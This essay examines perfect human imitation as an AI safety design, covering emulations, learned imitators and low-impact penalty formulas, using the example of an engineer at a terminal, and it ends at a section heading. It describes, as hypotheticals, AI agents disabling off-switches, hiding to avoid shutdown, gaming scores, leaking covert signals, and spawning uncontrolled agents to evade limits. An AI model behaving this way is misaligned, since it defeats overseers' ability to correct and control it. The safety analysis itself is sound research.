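# Perfect imitation of a person: its effects on the world, and what it would take for an AI to do nothing but imitate

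## What a perfect imitator of a person is

A perfect imitator of a person is a hypothetical machine that behaves exactly as one particular person would. Philosophers and computer scientists have discussed such machines mostly as copies of a brain running on a computer. AI safety researchers also treat them as an ideal to design towards. People have long experience of what other people do, and if an AI did only what a trusted person would do, its builders might not have to spell out what a safe AI should want.

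An engineer sits at a terminal for eight hours and answers requests, sometimes with a question of her own. A site manager asks whether a bracket will carry a pump, a client sends a drawing to check, and a colleague wants a control script rewritten. On another day, a machine takes her place, receives that day's requests, and sends what she would have sent. Does the machine affect the world in any way that she would not have? And can anyone tell that it is *trying* only to imitate her if all they know is that the answers match?

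### Two ways to copy the engineer

One way is to copy her brain. An emulation is a simulation of a person's brain detailed enough to reproduce their thinking and behaviour; the full form is called whole-brain emulation. The builders would record each unit of the engineer's brain (a neuron, say, or something smaller), including its state and its connections to the others, and then run a model of all the units together. If each modelled unit responds to its inputs closely enough to the way the original does, the whole model should respond as she does. This requires very detailed scanning but little psychology, because the builders have to know how neurons work but not how she judges a bracket. Nobody has yet done it with a human brain.

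The other way is to copy her record. A learned imitator is a model trained on a person's past actions to produce what they would do next. For the engineer, the record might be ten years of requests and her replies. Cruder imitators are common. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, started much of the thinking about imitation as a route to safe AI. His *How common is imitation?* (2016) points out that object recognition systems copy human labellers, translation systems copy translators and transcription systems copy transcribers, though few researchers describe the work as imitation. Those systems copy whoever supplied the examples, but the engineer's imitator has to copy her in particular.

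If both machines succeed, no request sent to the terminal will tell them apart, but they may work very differently inside. The emulation reaches an answer through simulated versions of her own steps, while the learned imitator may use any method that predicts well. In *Against mimicry*, an essay on Arbital, a website where several alignment researchers debated these questions in 2015 and 2016, Christiano notes that someone who wants to predict a human's plan might well use a planning algorithm. The emulation might reply "check the weld first" because of a simulated memory of a weld that failed, and the learned imitator might give the same reply because it has learned that she brings up welds in most bracket requests.

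The difference starts to matter in cases the record doesn't cover. Yudkowsky (2015) gave an example in an exchange with Christiano. (Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment.) A person looks into ten barrels and names the colour of the balls in each, while an AI that cannot see inside predicts what the person will say. The first nine barrels hold red balls, so the AI sensibly predicts "red" for the tenth, but those balls are white and the mistake is glaring to the person. Yudkowsky used the barrels to represent human judgments that past behaviour does not determine. He thought that examining someone's brain at the molecular level might make it possible to cover all such judgments, but that this would involve some "mindcrime", his word for wrongs done to conscious minds that exist inside a computation. A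 perfect imitator gets the tenth barrel right by definition, however it was built, but this leaves open whether one could ever be built from records alone.

### Why "perfect" means equal probabilities

If the engineer could live the same Tuesday twice, with the same requests arriving at the same minutes, she would not type the same words both times. She might phrase a warning differently, or catch an error in the drawing the first time and miss it the second. So there is no single transcript for a machine to reproduce, and a machine that repeated one of her days word for word every time would behave quite unlike her.

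What a machine can match is how likely she is to do each thing. Write $h$ for the history so far, meaning everything that has arrived at the terminal and everything that has gone out from it, and $a$ for a possible next output. The machine $M$ is a perfect imitator of the person $H$ if

$$P_M(a \mid h) = P_H(a \mid h)$$

for every output $a$ and every history $h$ in a stated range. The range of the imitation is the set of situations in which the match has to hold; here it is whatever could reach the terminal in eight hours. Timing belongs to the output, so a machine that sends in four seconds a reply that takes her twenty minutes has failed. And if the people writing to the terminal react only to what comes back from it, step-by-step equality carries over to the day as a whole: any complete transcript is exactly as likely with the machine in the seat as with her.

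Learned imitators already train towards a target of this kind. Arbital's *Safe training procedures for human-imitators* describes a method called retrodiction. The model assigns a probability to each possible answer, and its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the answer the human actually chose. Suppose the engineer approves a certain kind of bracket seven times in ten and asks for the drawings the other three. A model that gives these two answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 scores about −0.76 on average (in natural logarithms). An even split scores −0.69, and her own proportions, 0.7 and 0.3, score −0.61, the highest average possible. A model that is certain she will approve picks her most likely answer every time, and its score falls to minus infinity the first time she asks for the drawings.

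A person's rare answers may matter most. Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed a "genie", an AI that carries out a human operator's orders, and a "pseudo-genie", which replaces the operator with predictions of her. Christiano claimed that the pseudo-genie would fail catastrophically only if a prediction was inaccurate or the genie itself would have failed. Yudkowsky largely agreed, but he worried that small divergences would add up. If the operator has an independent one per cent chance of saying something important in each of a hundred rounds, she has about a 63 per cent chance of saying it at least once. A predictor that always goes with the best guess would never say it, because in any single round the best guess is that she won't. An imitator avoids this failure if it gives each answer with the same probability as the person would.

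He added that the operator on round one hundred has lived through ninety-nine rounds, and that her behaviour might differ if she had not. The machine therefore has to answer the last request of the afternoon as the engineer would when tired after a full day of requests, with the morning's argument about the pump still in mind. An emulation that has worked through the day carries this in its simulated memory, but a learned imitator has to reconstruct it from the history $h$.

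### Imitation as a design for AI

*Imitation-based agent* (Yudkowsky, 2016) defines such an agent as one whose central operation is to output the behaviour that matches as closely as possible what a reference human would do. A standard agent instead repeatedly observes, predicts what would follow from its possible actions, and acts on the prediction. Yudkowsky also allowed the name "pseudoagent" for the design and credited its invention to Christiano, who wanted it as the base case for larger schemes in which AI systems imitate a human who already has AI help.

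The definition came with two hopes. The first was that imitation would be much easier to specify with supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers, because the builders need a record of behaviour and no formula for a good outcome. The second, which Yudkowsky hedged with a "maybe", was that imitation would remove many of the bad behaviours that come from pursuing goals and that the human would plainly never show. For example, an AI scored on keeping the queue of requests short might block the site manager's messages to improve its score. A perfect imitator of the engineer would not block them, because she does not.

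Christiano called the simplest version a "copycat", an agent that predicts what its user would do in a situation and does it. It is unclear what it means for a human to be in the AI's situation, so in Arbital's essay he pictured the user operating the AI by remote control. The user still acts in their own interest, but their outputs have the same format as the AI's. This picture is hardly needed for the engineer, who already works through a terminal and can send only what the machine could send.

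The person being imitated takes phone calls, hears the workshop through the wall and remembers lunch, and the machine receives none of this. Christiano left the predictor to estimate her behaviour from the readings it does have. Suppose a supplier calls about bad steel on one day in ten, and the call changes her answer. Over many days, a perfect imitator gives the changed answer as often as she does, but the days on which it does so are unrelated to the supplier's calls. "What she would do" therefore depends on a decision about which of her inputs to count.

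Christiano claimed as the copycat's advantage that it "never does anything you wouldn't do". It will not plot to take over the world unless its user would do so in its place. He valued this guarantee because it is broad, simple and easy to understand. In a related post on Arbital, he argued that even a rough copy would keep much of the benefit, because it takes only the vaguest understanding of humans to guess that users do not use their own software to kill themselves. Yudkowsky, as Christiano reports there, objected that a predictor might learn a slightly wrong theory of what humans want and act on it with lethal results. Christiano replied that this would be a comically bad prediction, and that the open question is how hard it would be for a machine to recognize that. The dispute does not apply to a perfect imitator, which makes no bad predictions, but it applies fully to any imitator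 that someone might actually train.

Christiano himself concluded that the copycat is seriously flawed, because real machines cannot match human performance exactly and the closest match available may be a bad one. For example, if a robot is too slow to stack blocks as a person does, its closest match may be to copy the person's failures. A perfect imitator avoids this objection because it is assumed to copy exactly. That makes it worth studying, since any problems that remain do not come from inaccurate copying.

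Even so, the guarantee is only as good as the person. A commenter under *Just imitate humans*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objected that humans are reasonably benign while they hold little power over others, but quickly turn against one another in unusual circumstances. The engineer's eight hours of bracket requests cover a mild range of situations, and her record there has no bearing on how she would act with control of a national power grid. The guarantee also covers only the copy's actions, not their consequences.

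### Low-impact AI, and the question it raises

A separate proposal, low-impact AI, aims to limit side effects by having the AI do its task while changing little else. In the standard example, from Arbital's *Low impact*, an AI is told to paint all cars pink. It could do this with ordinary paint, which would surprise the owners, or with pink nanomachines that keep copying themselves after the cars are done and consume some bystanders. The hope is that "have few side effects" is a simpler idea to teach a machine than a list of every bad effect to avoid, since each entry on the list depends on human values and the list omits whatever its writers failed to imagine. The idea has proved hard to turn into a formula. In his comments on Arbital, Christiano preferred an AI that treats the order to paint the cars as evidence about which individual steps the user would approve. Since users mind large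 side effects, this AI would have reason to avoid them.

Taylor et al. (2016), in a research agenda on aligning advanced machine learning systems, list robust human imitation and impact measures as separate problems. Even a perfect solution to the first would not solve the second, because a machine that does exactly what a person would do can still affect the world in ways the person would not. An engineer who spends a day at a terminal leaves the world much as it was. A machine that does the same work in her place also draws power, and people can learn that it exists. It can run at midnight or in a thousand copies, and it frees the engineer to spend those eight hours on something else.

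That puzzle combines several questions that can have different answers. The first is what the copy changes in the world, which depends on whether we compare the machine with the engineer in her seat, an empty seat, or a world in which nobody built the machine. The second is what the copy is trying to do, and matching outputs are weaker evidence of this than they seem. An emulation of the engineer is presumably trying to get the bracket right, as she is, and not to imitate anyone. The third is how anyone could build such a copy, since what a system learns from being rewarded for accurate prediction may not be what its builders intended. Researchers still disagree about the risk. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) examines six published arguments that an advanced learner trained to imitate humans could threaten human extinction, and concludes that all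 six are flawed.

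## Choosing what to compare the imitator with

A client sends a drawing to the engineer's terminal with a weld that will crack under load. She would catch the fault nine times in ten, and so does the machine that takes her place. How much the machine changes the chance that someone catches the fault depends on what would have happened without it. If nobody would have checked the drawing, the machine raises the chance from zero to 0.9. If the engineer would have checked it herself, the machine adds nothing. If the firm would have sent a junior colleague who catches such faults six times in ten, the machine adds 0.3.

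All three figures are right, because impact is a difference between two courses of events, and someone who asks whether a perfect imitator has an impact "beyond imitation" has described only one of them. The other is the baseline. In *Low-impact agency*, a review of the field, Naiff and Goel (2023) list a baseline as one of three things that any account of impact needs, along with a way to measure the distance from it and a model that predicts what an action will do.

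A perfect imitator makes as much difference through the terminal as the engineer would, if the alternative is an empty seat. It approves the brackets she would have approved and makes her mistakes. If she would otherwise be doing the job herself, the imitator's outputs by definition make no difference to the odds of what happens. The imitator may miss the crack on a day when it matters, and nobody can say whether she would have caught it that day, only that she would have had the same one-in-ten chance of missing it.

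The firm's accountant would probably choose the junior colleague as the baseline, since that comparison shows what the firm gives up by using the machine. But suppose the stand-in is a second machine of the same kind, which starts up only if the first one fails. Measured against this baseline, the first machine makes no difference, because the second would have done the same work. If they swap roles the next day, the second makes no difference either, even though the two together answer every request.

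### Effects that bypass the terminal

The machine is also a physical object, which the definition of a perfect imitator leaves out. If it draws 700 watts, it releases 5.6 kilowatt-hours of heat into the room over the eight hours, whereas a seated person, at about 100 watts, releases about 0.8. Someone had to manufacture the chips and find a place for them. The circuits also emit radio noise, which a machine could in principle shape into a message.

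Yudkowsky gave an example of a similar leak in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*. Someone asks an AI for a program that solves Rubik's Cubes and gets one that works, but the program also uses the computer's memory to send mobile-phone signals. He argued that an exact imitation of a person would avoid this problem, because its outputs have only the properties that the person's outputs have. This argument applies to the program, which is part of the imitator's output, but not to the memory of the machine that wrote it. That machine could still send signals through its own memory even if its output matched the engineer's word for word.

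What people believe about the machine probably matters more than its heat. A site manager who learns that a machine is checking his drawings may ask for a second opinion, or send trick questions that he would never have sent to the engineer. Let $k$ stand for what people believe about who is answering, $m_t$ for the $t$-th message to arrive, $a_t$ for the reply to it, and $h_{t-1}$ for everything that came before. The probability of a whole day's transcript is then

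$$\prod_t P(m_t \mid h_{t-1}, k)\; P(a_t \mid h_{t-1}, m_t).$$

Perfect imitation makes the second factor, how messages are answered, the same for the machine as for the engineer. It doesn't do this for the first factor, the messages people send. Those stay the same only if people's beliefs about who is answering don't affect what they send, or if they believe the same thing in both cases. Otherwise the machine answers as she would, but it receives different questions than she would.

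News that an AI has done something can also spread beyond the people at the other end of the terminal. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, thought this news alone might affect later AI development, economic policy and even philosophy, as people reported it and commented on it. They therefore put their imagined AI in a sealed box to hide the fact that it was running, not to stop it from acting.

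But secrecy has effects too. A site manager may rely on an approval because he thinks it came from the engineer, who answers for her mistakes, when it really came from the imitator. Meanwhile, the engineer spends her Tuesday at another site, perhaps catching a bad weld.

### The world with the AI on, and with it off

Armstrong and Levinstein wanted a penalty that would keep even a very powerful AI from changing the world much. Their basic definition compares the world in which the AI is turned on with the world in which it stays off. A signal runs along a wire to turn the AI on, passing through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. Call the signal's arrival $X$ and its failure to arrive $\neg X$. Because the gas gives $\neg X$ a nonzero probability, the AI can estimate what the world would be like if it had stayed off.

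They then describe each possible world $w$ by a list of values, $V_w$, for millions or billions of unrelated variables. Their examples include the air pressure in Dhaka, the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Worlds with the same values count as the same world, which stops the penalty from responding to every displaced atom. One version of the penalty is

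$$R = \max_w \left| P(V_w \mid X) - P(V_w \mid \neg X) \right|.$$

The penalty $R$ is the largest gap, across all combinations of values, between a combination's probability with the AI on and its probability with the AI off. The AI maximizes $U = u - \mu R$, where $u$ is its score on the task and $\mu$ sets the weight of the penalty.

Suppose the list for the engineer's imitator has only one variable, whether a certain pump is running by evening, and the probability of that is 0.9 with the machine on and 0.2 with it off. The penalty $R$ is then 0.7. A saboteur that lowered the probability from 0.9 to 0.2 would get the same penalty, because the formula deliberately ignores whether a change is good or bad. An imitator of a competent person is therefore penalized for doing her ordinary good work. An AI that maximized $U$ could reduce the penalty by being less useful than she is, and with a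 large enough $\mu$ its best plan would be to send nothing.

Armstrong and Levinstein considered starting with a very large $\mu$ and lowering it until the AI did something helpful. They doubted that this was safe, because the AI might stay idle through a million small reductions and then become dangerous at the next, skipping the useful range. There might be no useful range at all if any visible action by an AI has large consequences.

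Taken literally, the formula also has a technical weakness, because it can give a catastrophe almost no penalty. Suppose there are fifty-one yes-or-no variables, of which one records whether humanity survives and the other fifty are as unpredictable as coin flips. An AI that turned survival from certain to impossible, and left the others alone, would change the probability of any one combination by at most $2^{-50}$, which is less than one in a quadrillion, and that would be the whole penalty. Adding up the sizes of the changes instead of taking the largest gives 2, the highest possible total. Armstrong and Levinstein offered the maximum only as one option among several, so this counts against the formula more than against their approach.

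They knew that a useful AI has to affect something, and two of their adjustments bear directly on imitation. One is to exempt the output. If the AI stays off, a simple backup sends a random message, so that any particular output $O$ could have appeared either way. The penalty then compares worlds that share the same output:

$$R = \max_w \left| P(V_w \mid X, O) - P(V_w \mid \neg X, O) \right|.$$

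This comparison excludes the consequences of the message but still counts everything else the AI does. For the engineer's imitator, the effects of her good work no longer count, but the electricity it uses still does. As Armstrong and Levinstein stressed, the message can still be as dangerous as before.

The other adjustment is to have a human, a whole-brain emulation or a chatbot answer from the box if the AI stays off. A coherent reply then no longer reveals that the AI was on, and the AI can best keep its impact low by imitating this stand-in perfectly and doing nothing more. An engineer who served as the stand-in and then went home and talked about her day would also make the two worlds differ. A footnote raises the possibility that the human should be someone about to die or sworn to eternal silence.

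Armstrong and Levinstein wanted better advice than the stand-in would give, so they treated this result as a restriction to get around. They compared only worlds in which things had gone well. In one example, an AI recommends one of a thousand stocks, and if the AI is off, a random choice replaces its recommendation. The owners later announce whether their stock beat all the others. Without the AI, its chance of doing so is one in a thousand. The AI is allowed to make the announcement of a win much more likely, but the world that follows has to resemble one in which a random choice happened to win. By the same method, the engineer's machine could be allowed to catch the cracked weld every time, provided that everything else looked as it would on a day when she happened to catch it.

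Another of their measures, based on detection, is roughly how large a random sample of facts about the future an ideal reasoner would need before the odds that the AI had been on shifted by a factor of ten. When the alternative is the engineer, and people believe the same thing either way, the transcript never shifts the odds, because the AI and the engineer are equally likely to give each reply. The evidence has to come from somewhere else, such as the electricity meter. In their version with a list of variables, Armstrong and Levinstein would leave out the AI's own electricity use and include the whole county's, in which one machine's share should be too small to detect.

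### Counting options instead of facts

Later proposals replaced the long list of facts with a record of what an agent could still bring about. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, began with how easily an agent can get from one state of the world to another. The reachability of state $y$ from state $x$ is

$$\rho(x;y) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{N_\pi(x;y)}\right],$$

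where $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that plan $\pi$ takes to get there and $\gamma$ is a number no greater than 1. With $\gamma$ below 1, nearby states score close to 1, distant states score less, and states that the agent can never reach score 0. Relative reachability compares the actual state $s$ with the baseline state $s'$ across the set $S$ of all states:

$$d(s;s') = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{z \in S} \max\big(\rho(s';z) - \rho(s;z),\, 0\big).$$

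In words, it is the average loss of reachability, with gains counted as zero.

Suppose the engineer's machine sends the workshop an instruction to cut a steel plate, and ordering a new plate takes ten steps. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the reachability of having a whole plate falls from 1 to $0.9^{10}$, or about 0.35, so that state adds 0.65 to the sum. A running pump makes new states reachable, which adds nothing. So if the baseline is "switched off", this measure penalizes the engineer's good work less than Armstrong and Levinstein's does, but it still penalizes her for whatever she uses up, even if she meant to use it up.

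"Switched off" can mean different things, and Krakovna and colleagues showed that the choice of meaning changes what an agent has reason to do. In one of their simulated worlds, a dish of sushi moves along a belt towards a hungry person. An agent penalized for any departure from the starting state takes the sushi off the belt to stop the person eating it, which can't be undone. In another, an agent earns a reward for saving a vase from falling off a belt. If the baseline is a world in which the agent never acted, the vase breaks in the baseline, so the agent saves the vase, collects the reward and then puts the vase back on the belt to match the baseline. The researchers avoided both problems with a stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that step alone.

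Over a day at a terminal, the stepwise baseline compares each reply with sending nothing at that moment. But sending nothing isn't always neutral, and it could be the worst reply if the machine has just told a crane operator to lift and he asks whether to stop. Naiff and Goel describe the same problem for a self-driving car that is approaching a bend and will crash if it does nothing.

Krakovna later moved away from the stepwise baseline. On AXRP, an AI safety research podcast, she gave the example of an agent that has to open a door to go shopping. Once the door is open, that becomes the default, and the penalty discourages the agent from closing it. The engineer would have the same problem if she cut power to a pump for a test and then wanted to restore it. Krakovna added that "doing nothing" is easy to define in a toy world but not in the real one. At the terminal it could mean a blank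 screen, an automatic away message or no terminal at all, and the site manager would react differently to each.

Attainable utility preservation is a related penalty, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, based on goals instead of states. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary goals besides the real task. For each goal $i$, $Q_i(s,a)$ is the most the agent could achieve on it after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $\varnothing$ means doing nothing. The agent's adjusted reward is

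$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\, \frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)},$$

where $R(s,a)$ is now the ordinary task reward and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. In words, the agent pays for the total change in its ability to pursue the other goals, as a share of the ability it would have had by doing nothing. The goals can be arbitrary. In grid worlds with side effects such as shoving a crate into a corner for good, five randomly generated goals were enough.

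The absolute value signs mean that the agent is penalized for gains in ability as well as losses. Turner and colleagues included gains because otherwise an agent about to be turned off could hide without penalty, since staying on increases what it can achieve. This can penalize the engineer's imitator where relative reachability would not. If the imitator gives good answers all morning, the site manager comes to trust it, and by the afternoon he will do more on its advice. It can now get more done, so the penalty can go up, even though the engineer would have earned the same trust.

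The experiments penalized the agent even for succeeding. Reaching the target square earned it a reward of 1 and ended the run. Ending the run also ended its chances of achieving any auxiliary goal, so the fraction in the formula came to 1 and the net reward for finishing was $1 - \lambda$. At the usual $\lambda$ of 0.67 this left 0.33, and with $\lambda$ above 1 the agent never finished.

The formula can also penalize delayed effects too little. Turner and colleagues describe an agent that will be shut down after two steps unless it disables its off-switch. Disabling the switch at the first step brings a penalty of only 1, because an agent that does nothing at that step can still disable it at the next. The penalty would be 250 if the comparison were with actual shutdown, using the discount from the experiments. For the same reason, an approval that the engineer could as easily send a minute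 later would bring almost no penalty, even if it committed the firm to a year of work. Comparing longer stretches of inaction after each choice helps with this.

The formula also has a loophole, because it counts only the agent's own abilities. Naiff and Goel point out that an agent can get around a limit on its own power by creating another agent that it doesn't control. The engineer's colleague wanted a control script rewritten. If the new script keeps making decisions after the machine has shut down, the machine's penalty may never include the script's power.

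### Subtracting what she would have output

A builder could replace "doing nothing" in these formulas with "doing what the engineer would do". *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) already writes attainable utility preservation with a designated baseline action, $a_0$, and the algebra doesn't require $a_0$ to be doing nothing. This suggests defining an effect as going beyond imitation if what the person would have output does not explain it.

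If $a_0$ is one reply drawn at random from those the engineer might give, a perfect imitator will often differ from it. If she approves a certain kind of bracket seven times in ten, an imitator that draws its reply independently from the same odds will disagree with $a_0$ 42 per cent of the time. A machine that always approved would disagree only 30 per cent of the time, so a penalty on disagreement would favour the machine that never asks for the drawings. The comparison has to be between the imitator's probabilities and the engineer's, so that a perfect imitator's penalty for its outputs is zero.

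Unlike the switched-off baseline, the corrected definition doesn't count repairing pumps, cutting steel or earning the site manager's trust against the machine, because the person it imitates would have done these things with the same probability. It fully counts a hidden instruction that she would never have put in a control script. It doesn't count her own errors when the machine reproduces them. That is right for a definition of imitation, although an error such as the cracked weld still harms the client.

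It fails on effects that don't come from the outputs themselves. Yudkowsky's definition of an imitation-based agent has the same limit, since it too concerns only whether the behaviour matches. Neither covers heat, radio signals, or what the engineer does with her free day. People's beliefs are a harder case. If the client discards a sound approval because a machine sent it, the engineer's probable output fully explains the approval but not the client's decision to discard it.

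The remedy is to keep the engineer as the baseline but compare the world where the machine does her job with the world where she does it, instead of comparing their outputs. Exempting the outputs, as in Armstrong and Levinstein's first adjustment, would hide part of the difference. A manager who sends trick questions gets different replies, and a comparison that holds the replies fixed misses the change in his questions.

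The difference between those two worlds will never be exactly zero. A little extra heat in one room eventually changes the weather somewhere. Armstrong and Levinstein give the example of an AI that serves a capricious voter apricots instead of biscuits and so tips a very close election. They would not call that high impact, because nobody could have predicted it. Limiting the comparison to predictable effects helps, but it still leaves open which ones matter. Naiff and Goel describe an AI whose actions slightly unbalance the Earth and, over a billion years, shift the orbits of the planets. Measured by the mass moved, that is a far larger impact than killing everyone. Krakovna told AXRP that a useful measure of impact probably has to include some information about what humans care about. Researchers disagree about whether to specify that information or have the machine learn it.

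Comparing the two worlds also assumes that the engineer could have taken the machine's place. She could have if the machine works at one terminal for eight hours. If it answers at a thousand terminals at once, no ordinary day of hers can serve as the baseline, because she could not have done the same.

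## What the person would do in the machine's place

The engineer has never answered a thousand terminals at once, so nothing in her record shows how she would do it. Someone could find out by running an emulation of her, but a learned imitator's behavior would be a guess.

### Where no person has been

An emulation of the engineer starts with her memories up to the moment of the scan. It would remember lying down in the scanner, and it could probably work out that it is an emulation. Suppose the site manager then asks whether he is talking to a machine. The engineer would truthfully say no, so a perfect imitator of her has to say no too. The emulation will say so honestly only if it believes that it is the engineer herself, so someone has to deceive it.

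The owners can also do things to the copy that nobody can do to her. They can pause it in the middle of a sentence, save its state, start it from that state a thousand times, or delete it. They can also run it faster. A faster copy isn't strictly a perfect imitator, because timing is part of the output, but it can still think what she would think in the same order. At 100 times human speed, it gets through an eight-hour day in 4.8 minutes. If the site manager takes ten minutes to reply, the copy waits the equivalent of almost seventeen hours at its speed.

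At that speed, one copy lives through 100 years in a calendar year, so for 1,000 copies the total is

$$1{,}000 \times 100 = 100{,}000 \text{ person-years}.$$

A firm of 1,000 engineers would need a century to do as much thinking. That figure includes time for sleep, which the copies might not need. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, pointed out that owners could save an emulation in its most productive state, start a fresh copy for each short task, and delete it afterwards. If 1,000 machines worked around the clock in this way, they would complete 438,000 working years of 2,000 hours each.

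A thousand copies of one engineer are still less useful than a thousand different engineers. If she misses one cracked weld in ten through random lapses of attention, two copies that inspect the same weld separately will both miss a crack only one time in a hundred. But if she misses those cracks because she never learned about that kind of weld, all thousand copies will miss them. In a firm with a thousand different employees, somebody will probably object to a bad order, but a thousand copies of one person share the same character and will tend to respond alike when given the same order in the same circumstances.

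### The case for trusting her there

Yudkowsky holds that an exact imitation of a human has exactly the same alignment properties as the human. (An agent is aligned with someone to the extent that it aims at what that person wants.) This is nearly true by definition, so whether the imitation is aligned depends mostly on who is imitated. Yudkowsky named Christiano and Carl Shulman as people he considered reasonably aligned, and he was more or less content for someone to give them control of the universe, expecting that they would later give it back. He also thought it was asking a lot of an imitation to remain a good person under odd strains, such as being one small part of an enormous bureaucracy of copies.

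Wyeth (2025), in *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, argues that an emulation could stay loyal to its original even while running much faster. He says he would not exploit his emulation for labour, and he doesn't think he would scheme against his original if he were the emulation. Both would still want to protect the same family and friends, and to know whether P = NP, an open problem in computer science. He takes this as proof that a more capable agent can, at least in principle, be aligned with a less capable one.

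Wyeth separates two claims. *Weak upload sufficiency* says that a typical emulation cares "at least a little bit" about its original. *Strong upload sufficiency* says that the two can be almost perfectly aligned, even to the point where the emulation acts on what the original wanted before the upload and gives its own well-being no special weight. Wyeth is confident of the weak claim and thinks the strong one approximately holds for some people but not all. To illustrate the weak claim, he imagines that an emulation of a randomly chosen, psychologically normal person gains unrivaled power. If its basic needs are met, he expects it to guard the original carefully and try to improve her life.

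He allows for exceptions. Torture could probably turn almost any emulation against its original, and an emulation that ran 10,000 times faster than everything around it might go insane. He expects competent operators to avoid both.

His evidence is mostly introspection about how he would behave in a situation he has never been in. The weak claim is also very little assurance to anyone except the original, since a copy could protect the engineer and not care what happens to the site manager.

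It may not even be good for the engineer, because some of what people want refers to themselves. Suppose she wants to go home to her daughter at five. Each of her thousand copies wants the same thing, but there is only one daughter. Because the copies share her values, they compete with her and with one another. Wyeth calls such values indexical. He accepts that an emulation's values would have to be "re-centred" on the emulation, and that this can fail in people whose values are strongly indexical.

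### Unusual power

Wei Dai, who has written widely on the philosophical side of AI safety, shares the worry raised under *Just imitate humans* about people who gain power, which he calls "human safety problems". More accurate copying doesn't help solve them. If controlling a power grid would corrupt the engineer, it would also corrupt a perfect copy of her, so a machine that stayed honest would not be an accurate copy.

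In the discussion under Wyeth's essay, Dai worried that people would do terrible things with the resources of entire stars or galaxies, or waste them. Another commenter recalled a charming chief executive who appeared to place no moral value on anyone else, and thought a perfect copy of such a man would threaten humanity's existence. The commenter worried just as much about otherwise decent people whose highest values include strict control over how others behave. Someone else pointed out that big differences in power have led to abuse throughout history, and that uploading would allow bigger differences than ever, with owners free to do whatever they liked to emulations on private servers.

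Wyeth answered that he wanted to emulate more than ten people, and eventually perhaps everyone, so that the others could band together against the bad ones, as people do now. He also wanted to select the first few batches carefully. Dai asked why the first batches would upload anyone else once they had gained power. Wyeth said that if he were among them, he would try to upload more people and would not seize sole control. That may well be true of him, but the plan still depends on the character of the people uploaded first.

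Running a thousand copies of one engineer adds no safety, because none of them is a different person who might restrain the rest. The simplest precaution is to leave the machine at its terminal, where her good record applies. Shulman suggested another, which is to put copies through exhaustive psychological tests and staged situations, so the owners could see what she does with a staged power grid before they give her a real one. Employers can't do this properly with a person, who remembers the last test and gets suspicious, but each new copy has no memory of earlier tests. Even so, the owners learn little unless the copy believes the staged grid is real.

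### A century in a year

At 100 times human speed, a copy of the engineer gets through a forty-year career in under five months. She may have been honest when she was scanned, but by then the copy has lived decades longer than she has, perhaps mostly in the company of other copies.

One commenter told Wyeth that his own values had changed in ten years, and that he would expect a much faster copy of himself to diverge quickly. Wyeth replied that people usually endorse the way their values change. He also felt protective towards his younger self, and the weak claim requires only that kind of affection. The commenter suspected that most of the endorsement was a tautology, because people judge the change by the values they now hold. This seems right, since a copy that had drifted into indifference towards the engineer would presumably endorse that too. Wyeth expects strong upload sufficiency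 to decay into the weak kind, or something worse, unless someone takes countermeasures. An emulation would have to go on studying the original just to keep up with what she wants.

Shulman's countermeasure is to delete each copy after a limited time and replace it with a fresh one from the same saved state. A firm could restart the engineer from the same Tuesday morning every 4.8 minutes, fitting 300 working days into each calendar day, and no copy would be more than eight hours past the scan in its own time.

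The drawback is that no copy remembers what the previous one learned. The economist Robin Hanson raised a related objection in *Shulman On Superorgs*, arguing that copies adapted to different tasks may have no easy way to merge into a single mind. A firm that always went back to one version would therefore innovate less, and that version might be worse at each job than a specialist. The firm could have each copy leave notes for the next, but notes can't replace everything that ten years of practice would have taught her.

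### Copies that act together

Many people would refuse to be deleted every eight hours, but Shulman was interested in those who wouldn't. He defined a superorganism as a group of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for shared aims. Some might join because they think survival consists in psychological continuity. Being deleted and replaced by last night's copy may seem no worse to them than forgetting an evening out. In a survey he cited, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if their body is destroyed and a functionally identical one is built elsewhere. Others might accept deletion for a cause, as a soldier accepts the risk of death.

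Competition would then favour people who accept long hours and don't mind being deleted. If emulations were cheap to copy, owners would make more of them until wages fell to the cost of the hardware. At that point, even a modest advantage in productivity would let one line of copies outbid the others for computers. An engineer who insisted on going home at five would be replaced by copies of someone who didn't mind being deleted, so her good character would protect nobody.

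Shulman thought that superorganisms would make it easier for a single group to take control of the world. Copies of one saved state could staff an army, a police force and a bureaucracy, and regularly resetting them to that state would keep their ideology from changing. The copies might enforce a liberal democratic constitution or a permanent totalitarian regime. He also imagined a war in which a first strike destroys the enemy, but retaliation kills 90 per cent of the attacker's population. Individuals who care about their own survival would have a strong reason not to strike, but a superorganism could treat the deaths as ordinary deletions and make new copies.

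The same abilities might prevent wars. Rival states could form joint inspection teams from copies of each side's trusted people and reset them regularly, so the inspectors could not take military secrets home. Treaties that would otherwise fail for lack of inspection might then be enforceable. Shulman also hoped that a world under unified control could avoid unrestrained competition, which might push emulations to modify themselves until they had lost everything humans value.

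Hanson doubted that shared values would achieve so much. He argued that agents with perfectly matched values can still coordinate poorly, and that keeping values matched across a large system may be expensive. Loyalty tends to be stronger in a team or a firm than in a nation. He thought that contracts, property rights and trade could secure most of the gains more cheaply. For example, a copy could agree before its creation that its life would end when it could no longer pay for its hardware. He expected organizations of emulations to be somewhat larger than human ones but saw no reason for them to grow to the size of a civilization.

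The thousand copies who all want to go home to one daughter support Hanson's point about coordination. But copies can act together without any plan or loyalty. If the firm tells them all to approve an unsafe bracket, and the engineer would rather walk out, most of them may stop work within the same minute. If the firm relied on her copies for every approval, it would have nobody else to ask.

### Whether the copy is someone

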